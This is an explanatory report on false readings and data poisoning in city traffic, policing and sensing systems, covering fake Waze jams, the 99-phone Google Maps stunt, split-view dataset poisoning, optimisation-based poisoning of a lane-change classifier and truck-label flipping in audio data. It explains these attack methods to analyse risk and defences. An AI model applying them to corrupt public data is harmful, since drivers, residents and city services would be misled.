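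Cities have much less control over residents' phones, vehicles and complaints. They can't inspect the devices, and most residents have no contract with the city that covers the accuracy of their data. The company or department that receives the data can check whether an account is new, whether a phone's movements are physically possible, and whether several people report the same thing. The last check fails against Sybil devices, which are many fake devices controlled by one attacker. Researchers have used them to put fake traffic on the navigation app Waze.

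Residents' data often reaches a city through a vendor. In June 2026 Washington's transport department, DDOT, announced that it would use a platform from the company Flow Labs to monitor more than 1,600 traffic signals, after a year-long pilot at more than 50. The platform uses data from connected vehicles and requires no new hardware, which saves the city the expense of installing and repairing sensors. But the city's engineers work with measurements that Flow Labs has calculated from vehicles the city does not own.

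Vendors also hire other companies to collect and label data. The Dutch research organisation SOMO found almost 500 companies in this business in the Crunchbase database, and reported that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which labelling services they used. A city that buys a finished product may therefore be two or three contracts away from the person who chose the labels. The city can ask the vendor to check that person's work, but usually can't check it itself.

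Public datasets and ready-made models come from even further away. A vendor building a truck counter might start with a model that another company trained on millions of pictures from the web, and adjust it with the city's 8,000. Some web datasets contain only web addresses and captions, not the pictures. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy the name and put a different picture at the same address. Developers who download the dataset later will get the new picture with the old caption. The NSA calls this split-view poisoning and estimates that, for about $1,000, an attacker can often buy enough expired domains to poison a dataset effectively. For one dataset, COYO-700M, the cost may be as low as $60.

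Wikipedia has a different weakness, which is that it publishes a copy of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can insert a false edit just before a page is copied, and the published copy will contain the edit even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. According to an analysis that the NSA cites, an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. These attacks are cheap but indirect. An attacker who wanted to change one city's truck counts would need to know which public data its vendor had used, and the false examples would still need to have an effect after the vendor had adjusted the model with local pictures.

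### Google's Green Light

Google's Green Light, launched in 2023, uses data from drivers' phones to recommend better traffic signal timings. By May 2025 it was running in 18 cities and had expanded to 114 intersections in Boston, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025). Sources differ on its current reach. Google Research's project page, *Green Light*, gives a figure of over 100 cities, while Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports about 20 participating cities. The larger figure describes where the service is "available", so it may include cities that have not changed any signals.

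According to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, Google collects anonymised tracks from people driving with Google Maps and uses machine learning to find places where cars repeatedly slow down and stop. It infers from these tracks where the intersections are and how their lights are timed, without asking the city for its signal settings.

A traffic signal's timing can be estimated from vehicle data. Suppose the first car in each queue at a signal starts moving at 8:00:10, 8:01:40 and 8:03:10. These times are 90 seconds apart, so the signal probably repeats every 90 seconds. If cars on that road stop during 50 of those seconds and drive straight through during the rest, the red light lasts about 50 seconds, leaving 40 for green and yellow. Macfarlane (2023) describes a similar method, in which one learned model estimates the cycle length from vehicle data, a second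 estimates the red times, and the green times follow from the result.

Real tracks are messier than this because only some of the cars in a queue send data, and a signal plan may start at a different time each day, which makes it hard to line up Monday's tracks with Tuesday's. Google also tries to infer the order of the green lights, whether the signal responds to waiting cars, and how well it is coordinated with neighbouring signals.

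Google then combines these settings with traffic patterns to model the intersection. According to Google's *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, the model covers the intersection's layout, patterns of starting and stopping, the light schedule, and how the lights and traffic affect each other. Another model represents how neighbouring signals interact. Google uses these models to look for improvements, such as moving a few seconds from one red light to another.

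The recommendation appears on a dashboard with the traffic trends that support it, and a city engineer accepts or rejects it. An engineer can apply an accepted change in as little as five minutes with the city's existing equipment. Engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored the recommendations because they had deliberately set the lights to favour buses or keep drivers off residential streets. Seattle reversed one recommended change because it brought no net benefit.

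These engineers were judging whether a change suited their city. They would find it harder to check whether the data behind it is accurate, because Google doesn't share users' data with cities. An engineer can watch the junction on camera or compare the recommendation with an older traffic count. But a suggestion to add four seconds to the eastbound green light looks ordinary, so a busy engineer may not check whether all the eastbound cars in the data were real.

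Google's privacy measures might give a little protection against fake phones. The City of Boston's *Project Green Light* explains that Google applies differential privacy to any driving trends it shares with the city. This technique limits how much one person's data can change a published figure, so it should also limit the effect of one fake phone. It would be much less effective against several hundred.

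Vancouver's pilot, which runs from July 17, 2026 to the end of 2027, keeps Google and the city more separate. Google has no connection to the city's signals, and the city does not give Google its timing plans or other operational data. Someone who broke into Google's system could not use it to change a traffic light in Vancouver. However, Google can't check its inferred settings against the real ones, so city engineers would have to notice any mistakes.

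After a city retimes a signal, Google measures how many stops drivers have avoided. If it used only the phone data behind its recommendation, false tracks could distort both the recommendation and the measured result. Boston reduced this risk by having INRIX, a separate traffic analytics company, help evaluate the results. Across newly retimed intersections in the second phase, delay fell by an average of 13.5% and unnecessary stops by 20%, according to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*. A fake phone that reported only to Google Maps would presumably not appear in INRIX's data, but a group of real cars driven slowly on purpose could appear in both companies' data.

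### Flock's hired labellers

Flock, the number-plate reader company, hires workers through the freelance website Upwork to label footage from US streets. 404 Media revealed this in December 2025 in *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*, after Flock accidentally exposed its training material and an online panel that tracked the labelling work. Some of the workers were in the Philippines.

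Slashdot's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers To Build Its Surveillance AI* reports that the workers categorised vehicles by make, colour and type, typed out number plates, and completed audio tasks. They sometimes produced thousands of labels in two days. Wilkins (2025) also covered the story but relied on 404 Media's findings, so it is not independent confirmation.

The exposed material shows that hired workers had access to the training data, but it doesn't show that any of them tampered with it. Workers who type out licence plates probably can't choose which pictures they receive, so one who wanted Flock's cameras to misread a particular car might wait a long time for a picture of it. Mislabelling a common type of vehicle would be easier.

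The company's chance of noticing false labels depends on how it checks the work. Suppose a worker produces 3,000 labels in two eight-hour days and deliberately gets 30 of them wrong. A supervisor rechecks a random 5%, or 150 labels. The chance that this sample includes none of the 30 false labels is about 0.95³⁰, or 21%. Even if the supervisor finds one or two, they will look like a tired worker's mistakes. Flock's actual checks may be stricter.

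### Federated learning

With federated learning, a city that runs the server can't check the pictures or their labels, because it receives only model updates.

*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) studies a system in which vehicles jointly train a model to recognise road conditions from camera images. In each round, the server picks some of the vehicles at random and sends them the current model. Each vehicle trains the model on its own pictures, whose labels may come from the driver or from labelling software, and sends back the new version. The server averages these versions and starts the next round with the result. If one vehicle's owner relabels "uneven" roads as "smooth", the false labels stay in the vehicle but affect the version it sends back.

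The effect depends partly on how the server calculates the average. Suppose ten vehicles are adjusting a single number, which starts at 0.50. Nine honest vehicles return 0.52 and a malicious one returns 0.12. The plain average is

(9 × 0.52 + 0.12) / 10 = 0.48

so one vehicle has turned a small increase into a small decrease. The usual method instead gives more weight to vehicles with more training data. If each honest vehicle has 1,000 pictures and the malicious one claims to have 9,000, the malicious vehicle gets half of the total weight, and the average becomes 0.32. The server can't count the pictures, so it has to take the claim on trust. Liu and Papadimitratos give every accepted vehicle equal weight for this reason. That removes the benefit of lying about the number of pictures, but an attacker could get the same result with nine fake vehicles.

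In their system, each vehicle needs a valid digital certificate to take part and sends its update over a secure connection. This confirms that the sender is a registered vehicle, but not that its labels are true. An attacker may have registered normally or infected an honest driver's vehicle with malware. The server could look for unusual updates, but updates from honest vehicles also differ, because one may drive mainly on icy mountain roads and another in a dry city centre. Expelling an attacker doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the updates the server has already accepted still affect the model.

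City projects that use federated learning still seem to be mostly at the research stage. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) names traffic prediction, pollution monitoring and infrastructure management as possible uses, and lists malicious participants and corrupted sensors among the problems to solve. In *Exploring Federated Learning for Thermal Urban Feature Segmentation*, Duda, Alibabaei and colleagues (2025) trained a model on heat images from drones flown over Munich and Karlsruhe. The model recognises warm objects such as cars and manholes so that engineers don't mistake them for leaks in heating pipes.

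Duda and colleagues treated each city as one participant. Munich supplied 700 images and Karlsruhe 93, so an average weighted by the number of images would give Munich 88% of the influence. With so few participants, a single corrupted one could do a lot of damage. But two city governments can sign a contract and inspect each other's procedures, which is not realistic for the owners of thousands of private cars. In this study, the researchers ran both participants themselves.

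Electricity forecasting is at a similar stage. *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025) describes models trained on data from 120 buildings and tested on thousands of others in three states. The researchers planned to try the method on their own campus next.

### Feedback loops

Some services influence their own training data through a feedback loop. A model's output affects a decision, the decision determines what people or sensors record, and engineers later retrain the model on those records. Electricity-theft detection can work this way, because the utility learns little about thieves whose scores are too low to prompt an inspection. The loop is much weaker in San José's bus system, which can record when a bus reached a junction whether or not the prediction was right.

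Predictive policing is the best-known example. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed it in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using a model from probability theory. The model city has two districts, A and B, and one police officer. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and visits the district that matches its colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. No crime in the other district is recorded that day.

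If the two districts have the same crime rate, the officer should visit them equally often. Ensign and colleagues show that this generally doesn't happen. The long-run share of visits to A depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on luck in the early draws. More data doesn't correct the error, because each district supplies new records in proportion to the visits it already gets.

Unequal crime rates make the result more extreme. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. If p is the current share of black balls, the expected share of black among newly added balls is

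0.11p / (0.11p + 0.10(1 − p))

When p is 50%, black balls make up 52.4% of the new balls, which happens to be B's true share of the crime. When p is 90%, they make up 90.8%. Their share of the new balls is always a little higher than p, so the proportion of black balls keeps rising, and in the long run the officer goes only to B.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents, which had 609 and 379. Based on estimates of actual drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the police visits. When the simulation added only crimes that officers discovered to its data, that area's share rose to 100%. When it gave equal weight to crimes that residents reported, the error shrank but did not disappear. They saw similar problems when they simulated PredPol, the commercial hot-spot product,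 retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents.

They propose a correction that doesn't require changing the prediction software. Before retraining, the police department discards some of its records of discovered crimes, and discards a larger share from the places its officers visit most. Suppose officers make 90 visits to A and 10 to B, and find one crime on every visit. The raw records show nine times as much crime in A. If the department keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, it has nine from each, which correctly reflects the equal crime rates. In the simulations, this brought the shares close to the correct values, although PredPol's predictions were still noisy.

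The simulations assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in every area, an assumption that Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful. If residents of one district are less willing to call the police, the correction may not work. The results show how a loop can arise and how large it could become under simple conditions, but they don't measure what happened in Oakland.

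The urn used by Ensign and colleagues also shows how a loop could preserve false records, although they did not study attackers. Suppose A and B have the same crime rate and start with ten balls each. Over many repetitions, A would get half the visits on average. If someone adds ten false records for A before the first day, A starts with 20 of the 30 balls, and its average share of visits stays at two-thirds however long the process runs, even if nobody adds another false record. With the correction, the urn approaches the true ratio from any starting point, so the ten false records would gradually lose their influence. The correction would not stop a person who kept phoning in false reports, because it applies only to crimes that officers discover themselves.

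## False readings in use and false records in training

Decision-time false data and data poisoning are easy to confuse because they can start with the same event. Suppose someone sends a city false reports of slow cars on a bridge. A signal controller may react within minutes and recover soon after the reports stop. But if the city also stores the reports, an engineer may use them months later to retrain the model that forecasts the bridge's traffic.

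### A dispute over terms

Transport researchers often use "poisoning" for both problems. In their survey, Wang, Wang and Ban admit to "a little abuse of the terminology" because they apply "data poisoning" to attacks on live decisions as well as attacks on training. They note that other researchers call attacks on live decisions "evasion" or "false data injection" and keep "data poisoning" for training data. Under the broad usage, their table lists ten kinds of attack on vehicle data, of which six affect real-time decisions and only one affects training. For the other three, the table marks the stage as not applicable.

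Other papers use "poisoning" just as loosely. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020) uses it for making a clear road look congested on a live map, or a congested road look clear, which involves no retraining. *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) compares the use of fake phones to an evasion attack, but also refers to data "poisoned" by them.

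The broad usage can be defended, since many transport systems have no separate training stage. Wang, Wang and Ban point out that only a limited number of the attacks they reviewed involve a specific type of learning model. An engineer securing a roadside detector may not care which program a false count reaches.

Readers can mistake evidence about live deception for evidence about training. If fake phones turn a road red on a map, the experiment shows that the map service accepted their false data that day, but not that anyone could make its forecasts wrong next month. The narrow definition separates these two claims, so it is better for judging the risk to training data.

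### Fake traffic jams on Waze

The best-known experiments on false traffic data are about ten years old. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2016), Wang, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the survey's, tested whether simulated cars could create a traffic jam on Waze. The app estimates traffic speed from its users' phones and sends drivers around congestion.

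To avoid affecting real drivers, the team chose quiet rural roads in Texas and usually ran the tests between 3 and 5 a.m. They scanned the area for real Waze users throughout and stopped two tests when users came near.

One slow virtual car was enough to make Waze show congestion on a road with no real users. The car had to travel below a threshold that depended on the type of road: 40 mph on a highway with a limit of 65, 20 mph on a local road with a limit of 45, and 15 mph on a residential street with a limit of 25. Tests on 18 other roads in five US states and British Columbia gave the same result.

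An empty road is an easy target because nobody there contradicts the false report. To see how Waze handled disagreement, the team sent a group of slow virtual cars and a group of fast ones past the same point at the same time, and changed the number in each group. The speed that Waze displayed was not the plain mean. It closely matched this formula:

displayed speed = (speed of larger group × cars in larger group + mean speed of all cars × cars in smaller group) / total number of cars

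Suppose three cars travel at 10 mph and two at 30 mph. The plain mean is

(3 × 10 + 2 × 30) / 5 = 18 mph

and the formula gives

(10 × 3 + 18 × 2) / 5 = 13.2 mph

Each fast car counts as if it were travelling at the overall mean of 18 mph instead of 30 mph. If one slow car speeds up to 30 mph, the fast cars become the majority and the displayed speed jumps to 26.8 mph, while the plain mean rises only to 22 mph.

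A rule like this makes sense if most reports are honest, because a single faulty phone affects the result less than it would affect a plain mean. It works badly when one person can supply most of the reports. However, the team inferred the formula from outside Waze, and Waze may have changed its method since.

In another test, three slow virtual cars passed through a stretch of road every ten minutes, and two faster ones represented normal drivers. The false jam stayed on the map for the full 50 minutes. Since the normal drivers were also simulated, the test doesn't show how many fake cars an attacker would need on a busy road.

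These attacks used decision-time false data and temporarily changed Waze's estimate of the current speed. A false jam disappeared after 25 to 30 minutes if no more cars came, or within two to five minutes once the measured speed returned to normal. The team did not test whether Waze stored the false speeds or trained a model on them.

The researchers checked whether the false data spread to Google Maps, which belongs to the same company. The false jams did not appear there, but invented accidents and roadworks did. Google's systems therefore routed the two kinds of report differently, even though both came from the same fake car. Finding out whether a false report could reach a training set requires tracing that kind of report.

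### Simon Weckert's 99 phones

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert released a video in which he pulled a handcart containing 99 smartphones through Berlin. Google Maps showed a traffic jam on streets with almost no traffic. According to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), each phone had its own SIM card and Google account. Weckert had the idea at a May Day demonstration, when he noticed that the map showed the crowd around him as a huge traffic jam. Other people later repeated the trick, once with only 20 phones.

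Weckert had to keep moving, and often had to pull the cart up and down the same street before a jam appeared, according to 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams*. When another vehicle using Google Maps drove past, the street went back to normal on the map. That one vehicle could outweigh 99 phones is hard to reconcile with a majority rule like the one inferred for Waze. Google may have treated a car moving at normal speed as good evidence that the road was clear.

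Weckert's phones accurately reported that they were on that street and moving at walking pace. The error was in Google's conclusion that they were in cars, so a filter for impossible positions or speeds would have found nothing wrong. "False reading" therefore has to include true measurements that someone has arranged to make a system draw a false conclusion.

Nobody outside Google knows whether the company stored records of the false jam and later trained on them. Weckert kept the date of the performance secret because he worried that Google might retaliate against the borrowed accounts. His secrecy would also have made it harder for an engineer to find and remove the records.

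### When a false reading becomes poisoning

Map services do use old data. Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Eyes on the Road*, explain that they combine recent reports with historical baselines, which describe the usual traffic on each road. Suppose a service learns the usual speed on a street at 2 p.m. on Saturdays from a year of past Saturdays, and someone creates a false jam there one Saturday. The false readings can poison the learned speed only if four things happen:

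1. The operator keeps the readings, or a total that includes them.
2. The readings pass the cleaning that comes before training.
3. An engineer or an automatic process uses them to fit the model.
4. They shift the fitted model enough to change its output.

Some operators don't keep the readings. The navigation service that Söderhäll and colleagues built for their simulation averages the speeds reported in the last five minutes, finds the fastest route, and discards older reports. A false speed can misdirect drivers during those five minutes but has no effect afterwards. Google evidently keeps some driving data for much longer, because Green Light looks for patterns in past trips.

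Cleaning training data can be stricter than filtering a live map, because a live service has to decide within seconds or minutes whether to believe a report. Someone preparing training data can wait a week and check a reported jam against a roadside detector or camera. But a simple rule that removes outliers can fail when false readings outnumber true ones. Söderhäll and colleagues give the example of Sboing, a navigation system that discards readings far from the rest. If an attacker supplies enough readings that agree with each other, those readings look normal and the rule may discard true ones instead, as it might have done with the one real car in Weckert's case.

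A system may also store data without training its model on it. The New York police tool Patternizr was trained on examples that end in 2015. A false burglary report filed today could lead it to suggest a wrong match, but would not change the model unless the department retrained it on newer cases.

Finally, the model may hardly move. Suppose the true speed on the street is 40 km/h and the false jam shows 5 km/h. If the service learns the mean of 52 Saturdays, the result is

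(51 × 40 + 5) / 52 = 39.3 km/h

which would make almost no difference to a driver. If the service learns the median, the false jam makes no difference at all. An attacker who returned on half of the Saturdays would bring the mean down to 22.5 km/h. On a quiet street with data from only three Saturdays, a single false jam would lower it to 28.3 km/h. Roads with few users are therefore easier targets both for live deception and for poisoning.

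A broken sensor can also meet all four conditions, but poisoning has to be deliberate. Weckert wanted to turn a street red on a map, so even if Google had trained on his data, he would have contaminated the model by accident. Intent matters for assigning blame, but the engineer has the same job of finding and removing the records either way.

### Cases near the line

An earlier Waze experiment came closer to poisoning. Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues (2014), in *Exploiting Social Navigation*, sent up to 15 fake drivers around the campus of the Technion, a university in Haifa, Israel. At first Waze showed no jam, however slowly the fake drivers went. The researchers concluded that Waze treated slow driving there as normal because traffic on the campus was always slow. They then made the fake drivers travel fast for 20 minutes before slowing down, and Waze showed a jam and began to recommend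 a different route across the campus.

Their explanation was that Waze compared the current speed with speeds it already had for the road. On this account, the fast driving had raised the speed Waze treated as normal, so the slow driving then looked like congestion. The false fast readings would have changed how Waze interpreted later ones.

Whether this was poisoning depends on how Waze calculated the normal speed, which the company had not disclosed. If it was an average of the past hour, the false readings soon dropped out and no fitted model changed. If Waze had learned it from longer records, the fake drivers had poisoned those records. The team did not report testing this, but could have done so by returning a week later and sending only slow drivers. A jam would have suggested that Waze was still using the false fast speeds.

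A model that updates continuously trains on readings almost as soon as they are used. Suppose a program forecasts the queue at a junction by multiplying the number of cars that passed the previous junction by a learned number, b, which is currently 0.5. Twenty cars pass, so it forecasts a queue of 10. Ten minutes later, a sensor that someone has tampered with reports a queue of 30. In response, the signal controller immediately gives the road too much green time.

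The program also treats the false reading as the queue it should have forecast. That forecast would have required b to be 30 / 20 = 1.5, so the program moves b a tenth of the way from 0.5 towards 1.5, to 0.6. The next time 20 cars pass, it forecasts a queue of 12, even if a technician has already repaired the sensor.

The damage fades if the later readings are true. After 20 true readings, the forecast for 20 cars is back to about 10.2. An attacker can easily influence a model that updates continuously, but may have to keep supplying false data because the model recovers by itself. A model that engineers retrain once a year is harder to influence, but a mistake in it can last until the next retraining.

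Exaggerated complaints are difficult for a different reason, which is that they overstate a real problem. Suppose a resident reports the same small pothole 40 times and calls it dangerous every time. The complaints may bring a repair crew sooner than the hole warrants. If the city later trains a model on the number of complaints from each street, the street may keep a high score long after the crew has filled the hole.

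All four conditions hold, but this isn't poisoning, because the resident only wanted a repair. It would be poisoning if the resident knew about the model and sent the complaints to raise the street's future score. The 40 records would look the same in both cases, so the city can't tell from them what the resident intended.

The city can limit the effect without knowing the motive by merging duplicates. In 2016, Waze already combined reports of the same type of event at the same place. Merging would reduce the 40 complaints to one, but it would not reduce complaints from 40 neighbours who had each agreed to report a different pothole. Arguably it should not, because those reports are true, and a city that discarded them as an attack would be ignoring residents who had organised.

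### Later tests and changes to the apps

Researchers can't ethically disrupt real traffic to measure the harm from fake cars, so Söderhäll and colleagues simulated 24 hours of traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles, half of which used the navigation service. A single fake car could divert a driver on roads with no other users, but it took between 4 and 12 fake cars on roads with real users, depending on which roads the attacker targeted.

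They then ran 54 larger attacks. The fake cars made up only about 3% of all the service's users but, on average, 76% of those on the targeted roads. Drivers who avoided these roads took an average of 20% longer on the changed part of their trip. The attack was harder than the 3% figure suggests, because the attacker still needed a majority of the users on the targeted roads. The attacks did not test the effect of false data on training, since the simulated service had no learned model and kept no history.

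Tests on real services continued after Weckert. Söderhäll and colleagues cite attacks that misled commercial navigation services, including one on Google Maps from a 2022 study by Eryonucu and Papadimitratos.

Waze's response to the 2016 research mainly addressed a separate finding, that strangers could use the app to follow individual users. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe the changes in *Ghost Riders*, a later version of their study. The app stopped reporting the positions of people who were not driving, hid the start and end of each trip, and removed an identifier that had made users easy to recognise from one trip to the next. Waze also began to require verification by text message before showing users identifiable information about people nearby. None of these changes checks whether a reported speed is true. The team suggested that phones could prove they were physically near other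 phones, which a simulated car can't easily do.

Google responded to Weckert with good humour, telling 9to5Google that it could distinguish cars from motorcycles in several countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon". It did not announce a fix. In 2025 Söderhäll and colleagues knew of no commercial navigation service with a method for preventing or detecting fake devices. This is weak evidence that no such methods exist, because companies have good reason not to tell attackers how their filters work.

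Cities may be able to check traffic data themselves. Tavori and colleagues compared traffic levels from the navigation company TomTom with vehicle counts from more than 200 street cameras in Manhattan. The cameras are useful because controlling fake phones does not give an attacker control of the cameras. The researchers simulated attacks by raising the congestion level in the data. Their program detected 91.5% of the changes when they raised the level by 0.05, and about 99% when they raised it by more.

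The program was designed to give live warnings, but a city could also use it to mark suspicious hours and leave them out of a training set. Smaller changes would be harder to catch. Turning a road red today takes a large change, but an attacker can shift a yearly average by repeating a small one for months.

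## How a few altered records change a model

An attacker who can alter only a few training records must choose which ones to alter and by how much. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as one optimisation problem inside another. "ITS" stands for intelligent transportation systems. The team includes Wang, Wang and Ban, who wrote the transport survey.

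### Two nested problems

The inner problem belongs to the city, which looks for the model that best fits its training data. The outer problem belongs to the attacker, who looks for a small change to the data that will move this best-fitting model to a chosen target. The attacker never touches the model itself. The symbols are:

- x₀ is the true training data, and x is the data after the attacker has changed it.
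- y is the list of learned numbers that make up a model.
- g(x, y) is the error that the city's fitting program tries to reduce when it fits model y to data x.
- S(x) is the best model for data x, meaning the y that makes g(x, y) smallest while obeying any limits that the engineers have set.
- y* is the model the attacker wants.
- δ is the largest change to the data that the attacker is willing to risk, and X is the set of datasets that are physically possible.

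The attacker's problem is then

choose x to make |S(x) − y*| as small as possible, with |x − x₀| ≤ δ and x in X

The vertical bars measure distance. The attacker wants to bring the fitted model as close as possible to the target while keeping the altered data close to the true data. The target might be a classifier that mistakes trucks for bikes. An attacker who only wants a bad model can drop the target and move S(x) as far as possible from S(x₀).

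A program that learns a single number shows how the two problems fit together. It learns how many seconds of green light a side road needs from the last three queues there, which took 12, 14 and 16 seconds to clear. The mean gives the smallest squared error, so S(x₀) = 14. An attacker who wants y* = 15 has to add three seconds in total, either by changing 16 to 19 or by adding one second to each record, which would be harder to notice.

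Each second added to a record raises the learned number by a third of a second. This rate of change is called the gradient. When a model has thousands of learned numbers, an attacker can't find the right changes by inspection. The attacker can instead calculate the gradient, change the data slightly in the most useful direction, fit the model again and repeat.

### Why a minimum green time defeats simple gradients

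Traffic models often have to obey physical limits. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts queues at a signal, where the green time has a minimum and maximum and each driver must keep a realistic distance from the car in front. The following numbers are invented to show the effect of one such limit.

On a quieter side road, the last three queues cleared in 5, 6 and 7 seconds, but the signal has a minimum green time of 10 seconds. The mean clearing time is 6, so the minimum raises the learned number to 10. If an attacker who wants 12 adds one second to a record, the mean rises to 6.3 but the learned number stays at 10. The gradient is zero for every record, so a gradient method stops, even though adding 18 seconds in total would raise the learned number to 12.

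When the mean is exactly 10, adding a second to a record raises the learned number by a third of a second, but removing a second leaves it at 10. The rate of change depends on the direction, so there is no single gradient and the usual formula doesn't apply.

Wang and colleagues solve this second difficulty with the semi-derivative, which measures the rate of change in one direction at a time. In the example, the rate is one third for adding and zero for removing, so the attacker would add. Their program calculates how sensitive the model is to each record and picks the record with the largest effect. It moves that record in the most useful direction, refits the model and repeats the process. It stops when the improvement becomes very small or the data reaches a limit.

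They also prove that, under certain assumptions, this method approaches any target that some permitted dataset could produce. Each step shrinks the remaining gap by at least a fixed proportion. If that proportion were 10%, at most about 12% of the original gap would remain after 20 steps.

One demanding assumption is that the gap is "strongly convex", which means roughly that its graph curves upwards in every direction in which the data can move. This rules out the quiet side road, where the semi-derivatives are zero as well, and even the first example, because adding one second to one record and removing one second from another leaves the mean unchanged. The team's experiment is therefore better evidence that the method works on real traffic data than the proof is.

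### Four moved points on US-101

The experiment attacked a classifier that predicts whether a car is about to change lanes. The data came from a public set of vehicle tracks on the US-101 freeway in California, which gives each car's position every tenth of a second. The classifier has two inputs, the car's sideways speed and its distance from the car in front, both rescaled to comparable units. It calculates

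score = −7.64 × (sideways speed) − 13.34 × (distance to the car in front) + a constant

and predicts a lane change if the score is positive. Before the attack, all the lane changes it predicted were real, and it found 93% of the real ones.

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew all the training data and the whole model. They chose a target model that gave the two inputs equal weights, and kept the altered speeds and distances physically possible. By the end, the program had moved four data points slightly and made the two inputs equally important. On a graph of the two inputs, a straight line separates "lane change" from "no lane change", and the change in weights turns that line by about 15 degrees. An ordinary gradient method made slower progress and stopped after a few steps.

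Four points can matter this much because the model is a linear support vector machine. It is trained to find the line that separates the two classes with the widest possible gap, so only the records closest to the line, or on the wrong side of it, determine where the line goes. An attacker with full knowledge can find those records, but someone who contributed four car tracks without that knowledge would probably have little effect.

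The experiment measured the model's weights, not the effect on traffic. Wang and colleagues give the classifier's error rates only before the attack, so it is unclear how many lane changes the altered version would miss. Cars far from the line would get the same answer from both versions. The team also doesn't state how many records the training set contained, so readers can't calculate the poisoning rate.

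The method also does not yet cover neural networks. A neural network can often fit the same data equally well in several ways, so S(x) would be a set of models rather than a single model. The team is working on that case.

### 48 truck labels in Melbourne

Wang and colleagues changed measurements. They note that recent research has favoured this approach because altered labels tend to be easier to detect. But changing labels requires much less mathematics. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) changed labels in the training data of a neural network that identifies vehicles by their sound.

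The recordings come from microphones at intersections with traffic lights in Melbourne. Dahme used about 9,600 clips, each with a single vehicle: about 8,100 cars, 600 trams, 260 trucks, 260 buses, 250 motorcycles and 220 bicycles. A program turned each clip into a spectrogram, a picture that shows how loud each pitch is at each moment. A small network then learned to classify the pictures.

For the attack, Dahme picked truck clips at random from the training set and changed their labels to "car", leaving the sound unchanged. The attacker needs no knowledge of the network but must be able to edit the label file, as a dishonest employee or a compromised labelling company could. Dahme trained three networks at each poisoning rate and tested them on correctly labelled clips that were not in the training set.

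| Labels changed | Share of all clips | Share of truck training clips | Overall accuracy | Trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 87.6% | About 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 26% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1% | 53% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 2% | 105% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

The third column is calculated from Dahme's figure of about 182 truck clips in the training set. With 48 changed labels, the attack success rate was 95.7%, and overall accuracy was the same as without an attack.

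### How overall accuracy can hide a lost class

Dahme argues that this result follows from the rarity of trucks. Let β be the share of trucks in the test data. Overall accuracy is then

accuracy = β × (share of trucks classified correctly) + (1 − β) × (share of other vehicles classified correctly)

If an attack affects only trucks, the second term doesn't change. The first term lies between zero and β, so the attack can't lower overall accuracy by more than β. Trucks make up 2.7% of the Melbourne clips, so a network that recognised every truck before the attack and none afterwards would lose 2.7 percentage points of overall accuracy.

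Dahme writes that this limit holds for any model and any method of attack. It does hold for any model, but only if the other classes are unaffected and the test data contain the usual share of trucks. If buses sound like trucks, for instance, the false labels might make the network classify all the buses as cars too, and it could lose another 2.7 points. If the test data contained equal numbers of all six types of vehicle, the fall could be up to 16.7 points.

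The error on the training data wouldn't reveal the false labels either. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which deep networks fitted completely random labels with no training errors, then failed on new data.

Dahme also claims that the loss of accuracy would be smaller than the normal variation between training runs, but doesn't report that variation for the unaltered network. Judging from the published percentages, the test set had about 1,440 clips, including 39 of trucks. A 2.6-point fall in accuracy would then mean about 37 more errors. An engineer who ran the old and new versions on the same clips would have a good chance of noticing the difference.

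### Checking the Melbourne figures

The reported accuracy is surprising because it didn't fall at all. Suppose the unaltered network recognised nearly all the trucks. Once the altered network classified 95.7% of them as cars, accuracy should have dropped by about

2.7% × 95.7% = 2.6 percentage points

For overall accuracy to stay at 87.6%, the network's accuracy on the other five classes would have had to rise from about 87.3% to 89.9% to offset the loss.

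A simpler explanation is that the unaltered network was already bad at recognising trucks. Dahme's measure counts only trucks that the network classified as cars. If the unaltered network had classified most trucks as buses or trams, the measure would be near zero even though the answers were wrong. The attack would then have replaced one wrong answer with another, without lowering accuracy. Alternatively, the "about 0%" may be a mistake, since it is the only attack success rate in Dahme's label-flipping results without a margin of error.

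The overall accuracy is another reason for doubt. A program that always answered "car" would be right on 84.4% of the clips, only 3.2 percentage points below the trained network. If the network classified every car correctly, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles. The University of Agder's *Automatic Detection of Vehicles based on Sound*, a blog post about a student project that used the same recordings, warns that a simple model quickly learns to favour the common classes and ignore the rest.

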